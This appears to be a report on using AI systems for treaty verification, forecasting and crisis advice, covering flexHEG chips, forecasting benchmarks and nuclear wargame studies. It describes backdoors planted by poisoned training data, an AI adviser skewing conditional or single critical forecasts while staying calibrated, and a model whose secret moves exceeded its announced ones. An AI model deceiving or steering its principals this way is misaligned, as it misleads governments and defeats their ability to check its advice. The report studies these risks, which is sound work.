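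2. The processor checks agreed facts about the AI chip's work and signs them with a secret key that it keeps inside the enclosure.
3. Processors in many enclosures combine their findings into one statement, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing. They need not reveal the exact amount.
4. If the states want enforcement as well as evidence, they load rules. The processor could refuse to continue a large training run until the model has had a required safety test.
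5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system erases the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. It can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip for good.
6. Every three months or so, the device needs a software update to keep working. The states could require several governments to approve any change of rules.

For the treaty on laboratory machines, a flexHEG device could sign a statement that a model with the agreed fingerprint read a particular set of files and produced only the attached answers. The statement would show that nobody had swapped the files after the device received them, but not that the laboratory had kept honest records.

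No one has built the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that secure enclosures have protected some chips for over 20 years. Those enclosures mostly had to resist thieves and hackers, but a flexHEG would have to resist a government that owns the building it is in.

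The states would also have to trust whoever designed the device. In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A designer of DES later explained that the suspicious part protected it against an attack the public did not yet know about. For Dual_EC_DRBG, leaked documents strengthened the suspicion, and the US standards agency withdrew the method. In both cases, outsiders had found a strange design choice but could not tell from it alone whether it was a deliberate weakness.

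Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the device together and justify each choice they make, or that each could make its own guarantee processor. In the second version, both processors check everything, and the device locks if they disagree. Neither state has to trust the other's processor, but either could cause a shutdown by making its own misbehave. This approach suits processors because two correct ones give identical outputs. Two honest AI models often word their answers differently, so states could use this approach more easily for yes-or-no findings than for a mediator's proposals.

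They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. With one compromised device, the chance is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore works much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than for protecting a secret.

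### When one state is well ahead

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the problem becomes fairly easy once everyone knows how to build advanced AI, because each state could train its own system and get its own advice. It is harder earlier, when one state leads and the other cannot judge what the leader offers. The leader may also refuse to hand over its model, because much of its bargaining power comes from it.

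The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both states could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model to confirm that they got the same result. This is the most hopeful answer to the problem of loyalty, because it examines how the model was trained instead of questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger's results give it some support, since an AI monitor that screened the training data found poisoned examples even when they were rare, though less precisely.

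Shulman thought Wiblin's suggestion was too optimistic for now, but still useful. People have managed to hide flaws in open-source software, where anyone could read the code. But a full record of how a system was built gives a saboteur more chances to slip up. Retraining is also a limited check, because poisoned data would produce the same disloyal model again. Inspectors would have to find the poisoned documents among many millions, and Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

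Joint examination can be made less work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer recheck selected parts of a model's fine-tuning, or later training, without repeating all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further and proposes a US-Chinese deal to publish the training methods used in leading data centres, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. With that much openness, states could examine each other's models routinely. But they would have to negotiate a far-reaching agreement before they could build a shared AI system to help them negotiate.

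Sceptics expect the weaker state to assume sabotage. Shulman himself compares an AI model to Windows, which Russian and Chinese agencies could search for any American backdoors without being sure of finding them all. He adds that the US military should have the same worry about its own contractors. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for better detection even if they never sign a treaty.

Suppose state A's best AI model is a year ahead of state B's, and each state must verify that the other has no more than 40 laboratory machines. If each uses its own model, A might catch 90% of breaches and B 50%. B may still accept this if it gets several chances to catch a breach, but its model could miss the same disguise every time. A also has better engineers to design such disguises, so B has good reason to ask for more access or more human visits.

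If the two states share A's model, B gets a better inspector, but one that may be working for A. A might agree to share it if FlexHEG devices let B use the model on sealed chips without copying it. The sealed chips would also protect any hidden loyalty to A, because B could question the model but not examine its weights. Lamerton and Roger's models usually passed that kind of test.

State B could use state A's model without trusting it. Shulman suggests that a weaker AI could cross-examine a stronger one, because checking an argument can be easier than finding it. Such checking works well for accusations. If A's model reports that B has 43 machines, it can cite the records for B to check. A finding that A has no hidden machines is harder to check, since B would have to search all of A's records. The treaty could require A to account for every machine on every day, so that B could check entries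 at random. If 1% of the entries were false and B could spot a false one, checking 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time, but it would not reveal a machine that A had left out of the accounts altogether.

The states could also reverse the roles, with B building the shared model and A checking it. A's engineers are most likely to find a backdoor, and B has no reason to suspect its own work. The states would have to accept a model that is a year out of date, and A might learn how to fool it while checking it. Last year's model may be good enough for counting machines against a list. It is less suitable for proposing terms for the whole treaty, because the states want the most capable model for that job and have no list against which to check its proposals.

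## Forecasts, the advice that can be scored

Even if a government cannot tell whether a proposed treaty is good, it can judge a forecast by waiting for the outcome. If an adviser gives a 70% chance that the rival's parliament will ratify by 1 April, the government will know on 2 April whether it did. One outcome proves little, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten, but a few hundred outcomes can separate good forecasters from bad ones.

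### How forecasts get their scores

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its forecasts imply, so about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of ratification scores 0.09 if parliament ratifies and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

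Calibration alone isn't very useful. Suppose parliaments ratify 60% of treaties. A forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster splits the treaties into two equal groups, gives one group a 90% chance and the other 30%, and is right about both rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better (lower) average score of 0.15 and can tell a minister which treaties are likely to fail.

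The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% can expect a worse score, 0.25 instead of 0.21. This is useful with AI because trainers see a system's answers but usually can't see its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who trusts the linesmen and is rewarded for every call that a perfect video review confirms. The referee does best by always making the call he believes is right. An AI rewarded for true answers is in the same position, as long as someone can check the answers.

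### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that they were barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real forecasting skill, whom he called *superforecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems against superforecasters and the public. Half the questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, against 0.081 for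 superforecasters. Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year.

Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. In October, Harford gave the scores as 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose models without special tuning. On this scale, an uninformed guess scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so even the best forecasters remain unsure about a great deal.

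The human scores date from July 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the humans had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise them. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

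A more awkward problem for governments is that entrants see the market's price on each market question, whereas a head of government asking about a secret laboratory has no market price to provide. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August, 442 of 527 entries had scored significantly worse than the market. None had done demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though the leading AI and the superforecasters came close. The Institute's basic models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

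Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus are a better guide to unaided skill, because the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, although they can still look up related markets. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professionals by 20 points a question on Metaculus's head-to-head score. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the gap at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

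AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and it works much faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

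### The subject that forecasters got wrong

The best forecasters have done badly on AI itself, which would be the subject of many treaties they might advise on. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, though slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

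AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

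AI forecasters made the same mistake. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. This miss alone would mean little, since a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that anything is wrong. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But nearly all the misses on what AI could do were underestimates. A government that asked the forecasters with the best records how close its rival was to a breakthrough could have received an answer that was much too reassuring.

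### Three tools for a ministry

Forethought's February 2026 sketches pair the forecasting system and the scenario simulator with a tool that analyses public sources. The forecasting system might warn an official when a question falls in an area where its record is weak, and suggest early signs to watch.

Forethought wants the simulator to flag unlikely disasters and the moments when a small change could alter the outcome. Harford points out that scenario exercises are also valuable because they make experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, a benefit that a minister would miss by only reading the simulator's output.

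The third tool is meant to explain current events. Suppose the rival announces that one of its laboratories has closed for repairs. An official could click on the announcement and get several possible explanations, the evidence for each, and an account of who gains if people believe it. The software would maintain and draw on a database of organisations and people. Forethought admits that plausible theories are easy to produce and hard to confirm, and that rivals would choose more carefully what to publish. It suggests turning each theory into predictions. If the repairs are genuine, for example, contractors should arrive by June.

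Forethought also suggests testing these systems on past events, using models whose training data ends before the events happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, warns that search engines sometimes return later articles with the wrong date, and that models can't disregard information about how an event turned out. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid both problems.

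### The course not taken

A single probability is often little help to a leader. De Neufville notes that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving leaders *conditional forecasts*, which estimate how likely an outcome would be if they took a particular course of action. But a leader can take only one course, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

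An adviser could exploit this. In the outbreak near the rival's laboratory, suppose the adviser believes the treaty has a 70% chance of surviving if the head of government waits and a 5% chance if she accuses the rival. She always chooses the course with the better odds. If the adviser reports its beliefs honestly, she waits, and it can expect a Brier score of 0.21. If it reports 1% for waiting and 5% for accusing, she accuses the rival, and it can expect a better score of about 0.05 because the treaty's collapse is almost certain and so easy to predict. Its false forecast about waiting is never scored, because she didn't wait.

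*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule of the usual kind, which treats every option alike, fully solves this problem if the decision-maker always follows the best-looking forecast. Researchers have proposed several ways round it:

- The decision-maker sometimes picks an option at random, so that every forecast has some chance of a test. A hospital can do this in a drug trial, but a president can't accuse a nuclear power by lottery.
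- The decision-maker pays experts in a way that cancels out their own stake in the decision, as Boutilier proposes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). This requires knowing what the stake is.
- Two advisers compete, and one gains only what the other loses. This is the method in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). If both give honest forecasts, neither profits from steering the leader towards an easily predicted result. It would fail if the two shared a hidden aim.

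The problem is also smaller for an AI trained only on questions whose answers nobody acted on, because trying to steer the outcome would never have improved its score.

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead. Leaders may accuse rivals mostly when the intelligence already looks bad, so war could follow accusations more often even if the accusations don't cause it. Alexander suggests that AI could help by comparing many cases that differ only in the leader's choice. Ten yes-or-no facts about a crisis make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for software.

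The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both futures. No one can do this with a real crisis, or check the results of a war game this way. About a year earlier, the Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

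### Rare and distant events

A tenfold error about the risk of war can make little difference to an adviser's Brier score, even after 100 crises. Suppose the true chance that a certain kind of crisis leads to war is 1%, and one adviser puts it at 1% while another puts it at 0.1%. After 100 such crises there is a 37% chance that no war has happened, in which case the second adviser has a slightly better score. If one war has happened, the first adviser's scores add up to 0.990 and the second's to 0.998, where lower is better.

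Long-range forecasts have a different problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers an expert who forecasts when a volcano will erupt. Most forecasters care more about how people will judge them next year than in 20 years. If they predict an early eruption and it happens, they get credit soon, so they have a reason to exaggerate its probability. An AI doesn't have to be impatient in this way, but its developers and the officials who buy it may be.

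*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away and using the results to weight their longer-range predictions. How to apply a short-range record to distant questions remains an open problem, according to the paper.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an adviser gives a 55% chance to events that happen 50% of the time. A government wants a test that wrongly flags a well-calibrated adviser only 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time, which are the usual standards in statistics. Over *n* questions, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.5/√*n*. The test meets both standards when the five-point error is about 2.8 times that size, which takes roughly 780 resolved questions. Detecting smaller errors takes far more questions.

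| Forecast for events that happen half the time | Questions needed | Time at ten results a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44 | 1 month |
| 60% | 190 | 4 months |
| 55% | 780 | 18 months |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9 years |
| 51% | 19,600 | 38 years |

With the 99 questions that Metaculus used in spring 2026, a test would catch the five-point error only about one time in six. The table's figures also hold only if the questions are independent. Twenty forecasts about AI progress that all rest on the same mistaken assumption are closer to a single test than to twenty.

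Scoring an adviser on more questions, however many, would not catch it if it distorted only the one that matters. Suppose it answers 1,000 routine questions honestly, then raises the chance of a surprise attack from 20% to 50% to push the government it advises to strike first. That distortion should worsen its average Brier score by less than 0.0001.

An adviser can distort every forecast and remain calibrated. Suppose a rival would back down 80% of the time in half of all crises and 20% of the time in the other half, and the adviser knows which is which. The leader it advises stands firm whenever the adviser puts the chance at 50% or more. If the adviser wants confrontation, it can say 50% every time. The rival backs down half the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the leader now also stands firm in the crises where doing so usually fails. The adviser's Brier score would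 worsen from 0.16 to 0.25, but the government would notice only if another forecaster did better. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies how much an expert with her own aims can gain by distorting forecasts while still passing a calibration test.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes Sandroni's 2003 result that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a forecasting test, an expert who knows nothing can find a strategy that is also likely to pass. The result covers a broad class of tests, but researchers have since designed others to which it does not apply. Comparing several forecasters on the same questions is a simpler protection, because an ignorant one will usually do worse than the others.

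### What a good record is worth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI systems will earn trust partly through strong forecasting records and partly by answering hard questions whose answers people can verify later. Forecasting takes many of the skills a strategic adviser needs, such as finding comparable cases, weighing conflicting evidence and knowing when to be unsure. Few human advisers have proved that they can forecast well, and most of the specialists Tetlock tested could not. A government that ignored an AI's record because it didn't cover the hardest questions would often be relying on people with no record.

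Some strategic advice also contains forecasts that the government can score. If the adviser predicts that accusing a rival will bring troop movements within three days and sanctions within a month, the government can check both predictions after making the accusation, though it never learns what waiting would have brought. Forethought likewise suggests that the parts of a scenario whose outcomes become known could guide how much to trust the rest.

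One reason not to rely on an AI adviser's forecasting record is that its skill has limits. AI did worse on conditional questions, and the best forecasters, human and AI, failed to predict how fast AI would improve. A larger problem is that the record is much better evidence of an adviser's ability than of its aims. A misaligned adviser would want to be accurate on routine questions to gain influence over important ones.

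A long record of good forecasts is therefore a good reason to rely on an AI adviser for similar questions, and a poor record is reason enough to drop it. For a decision about war, the record can show that the adviser is worth hearing, but it is weak evidence that the adviser is loyal. How much more evidence a leader should ask for depends on the stakes.

Governments could make selective distortion harder by mixing important questions with thousands of routine ones, so that the adviser can't tell which answers someone will act on. This would work best for questions that ministries ask every week, such as whether a rival will test a missile this month. In a crisis, the adviser would need the latest intelligence reports to answer well, and those would reveal that the question was real.

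## AI advice in military and diplomatic crises

In the hypothetical outbreak near a rival's laboratory, the head of government has only about a day to respond. Her reports are incomplete, and some are probably wrong. The rival will react to whatever she does and may mistake a precaution for a threat. If she makes a bad decision, she can't redo it. An AI adviser could help her with at least five tasks.

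| Task | What the adviser does in the outbreak | An error that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Cuts 400 intelligence reports to two pages | Leaves out the report of a burst pipe at the laboratory |
| Interpreting | Compares an accident, a weapons test and an ordinary outbreak | Treats a rare explanation as a likely one |
| Drafting options | Lists responses with their costs | Omits a private call to the rival |
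| Predicting reactions | Estimates what the rival would do after each response | Takes the rival's defensive steps for preparations to attack |
| Playing the adversary | Answers as the rival's leader in a rehearsal | Plays a generic hawk instead of this leader |

Armies have begun to use software for some of these tasks at lower levels of command. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that it can help identify friendly and enemy forces, collect intelligence and generate courses of action, although most such systems are still in development. AI has also played the adversary in a NATO game set in the Arctic. Drawing on that game, the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) concludes that a credible AI adversary needs transparent reasoning, and that future systems must reflect the leaders, institutions and strategic culture of the state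 they imitate.

### Games in which AI plays the leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested language models in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions shape what happens next. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of invented nations. They could send messages, negotiate trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. According to a brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the most escalatory model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback.

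In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), more than a hundred national security experts and a set of language models separately played the same two-move simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The models had 30 actions to choose from, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally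 the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
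|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were conciliatory, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game had a winner and taking territory brought a side closer to winning.

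Nuclear threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. All-out war happened three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident generated by the software turned into all-out war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios, because he built each deadline into a particular story. Still, a government that tested an adviser only on problems without deadlines could miss how it behaves when time is short.

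When Claude Sonnet 4 took low-level actions, 84% of them matched what it had announced. At the middle levels, where nuclear weapons become involved, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Bluffing is a legitimate tactic in a game like this one, but a model that behaved this way towards its own government would gain its trust on routine matters and then betray it on important ones.

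League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

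### Asking for a single recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing AI as an adviser, which recommends actions to someone else. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The other 75 cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

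The scenarios describe unnamed states, so the researchers could put different countries in the same situation. They also added details to some scenarios, such as a threat to the state's survival. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

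The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question.

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
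| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Based on these figures, if two officials in the same ministry put the same question to the same model, one would get a nuclear recommendation and the other a non-nuclear one for roughly 10% to 14% of the prompts. If only one of them asked, nobody would notice the inconsistency. Consistency doesn't make a model cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

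The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

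Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might recommend different things to different states. But an American official who used one of these models to predict North Korea's next move could overestimate the danger, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would reveal the error.

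The models' caution in a crisis did not predict how willing they were to sign a treaty. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM declined 72% of the time and Gemini 69%. These rates may partly reflect the answer choices, which allowed only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers reran a sample of the arms-control prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, which is how states usually negotiate.

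NDM Bench has no human answers to compare with the models', and it asks a single question where a real adviser would have a conversation. By the time it appeared on 3 December 2026, companies had also released stronger models than those it tested. Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

All those prompts were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the prompt's language changes the advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a game against a nation without nuclear weapons. The rules guaranteed that a nuclear launch would bring victory at no risk, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics.

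When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13% when its side was well ahead, but stayed at 100% when the sides were level. Five other models launched in at least two-thirds of runs, whatever the language. Changing the language could also raise the rate. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30% of runs in Portuguese.

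The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English, the launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the moral cost or the millions of lives at stake. In the English runs, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral language and in 11 of the other 17.

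The board-game framing limits what this experiment shows about real advice. Touchent used it because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Even so, a foreign ministry that tests its AI adviser in English shouldn't assume the results hold for staff who use it in another language.

### Why the models escalate

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear strategy through wargames, blame the models' training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and that far fewer explain how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The Decoder reports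 that Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked with Rivera on the 2024 experiment, suspects the same cause. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson think the objectives of the game matter more than the text the players learned from. Their players had learned from the same kind of text but showed restraint until Red was told to settle the dispute on its terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also had no set goals at first and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

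The other experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no instruction to win, and the models almost never recommended nuclear use, which fits League and Dawson's view. But models that faced identical questions recommended nuclear options at very different rates, which the rules of a game can't explain. Touchent also changed how often Claude launched by changing only the language of its reasoning, which suggests the texts a model draws on affect its choices.

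A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could put eight models through the same crisis, with and without an instruction to win, and with either a list of moves to choose from or free choice. Playing fifty games for each combination of model and conditions would total 1,600 games.

The game-design explanation is not very reassuring when the adviser serves a real government, because leaders in a crisis do have objectives. A president who asks how to end a dispute on her terms is giving the adviser much the same instruction that Red received. But the wording of requests can help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates two simple changes users can make to control how far a model escalates. It also notes that some escalation is desirable in a real conflict, so a model that always recommended restraint would be a poor adviser too.

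### What people do with the advice

In all these experiments, no person decided whether to follow the model's answer. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is handing a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already use models for advice that shapes their discussions. The effect of that advice depends on how often leaders follow it. If a model wrongly recommends a threat in one crisis out of five, and leaders follow that advice a tenth of the time, it causes a mistaken threat in one crisis out of fifty. If they follow it half the time, it causes one in every ten crises.

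Panda and Reddie object to calling games between models wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement and models playing each other produce data about models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players forget things, hold grudges and prefer some colleagues to others, as real officials do. Games between models are therefore weak evidence about how a crisis between human leaders would go, but better evidence about what an AI adviser might recommend, if the test resembles the way officials would use it.

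Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst before giving a final answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar group of 702 young, university-educated members of the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

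Both groups sometimes followed a machine's wrong advice, which is a form of automation bias, but they more often rejected correct advice, doing so in about 45% of trials. The crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, made a similar mistake in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

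The experiment is limited as evidence about crises. A cadet could check the wings and tail against a guide, but a president has no such guide to an adversary's intentions. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

In 2023, CSIS had experienced players manage a simulated crisis and varied what they knew about the rival's AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, its report on the exercise, concludes that the balance of AI capabilities probably doesn't change how likely players think escalation is. The exercise tested how leaders respond to a rival's AI, but not how they respond to their own AI adviser. To test that, the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes games in which some teams have AI decision support and others don't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison with senior officials in a diplomatic crisis.

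Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day. They call for more research into whether language models are safe and whether people can understand their reasoning, because military organisations already use these models in wargames that inform real decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It points out that two states could sign an arms-control agreement and then each rely on its own model to decide what to do under it.

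### The case for mapping escalation

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thinks it would be a mistake to keep AI out of nuclear planning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), he accepts that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But planners have to guess how an adversary would react to each option, in circumstances with almost no precedent. He argues that if AI can do that better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

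In one hypothetical scenario, planners ask a model with knowledge of China's leaders, aims and forces what would happen if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

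Numbers like these could help a planner who had thought only about the most likely response, since they add up to a 12% chance of nuclear attack. But the planner can't check them, because no government has a record of such crises to score them against. The benchmark's repeated runs suggest that a model might also give quite different numbers if asked again.

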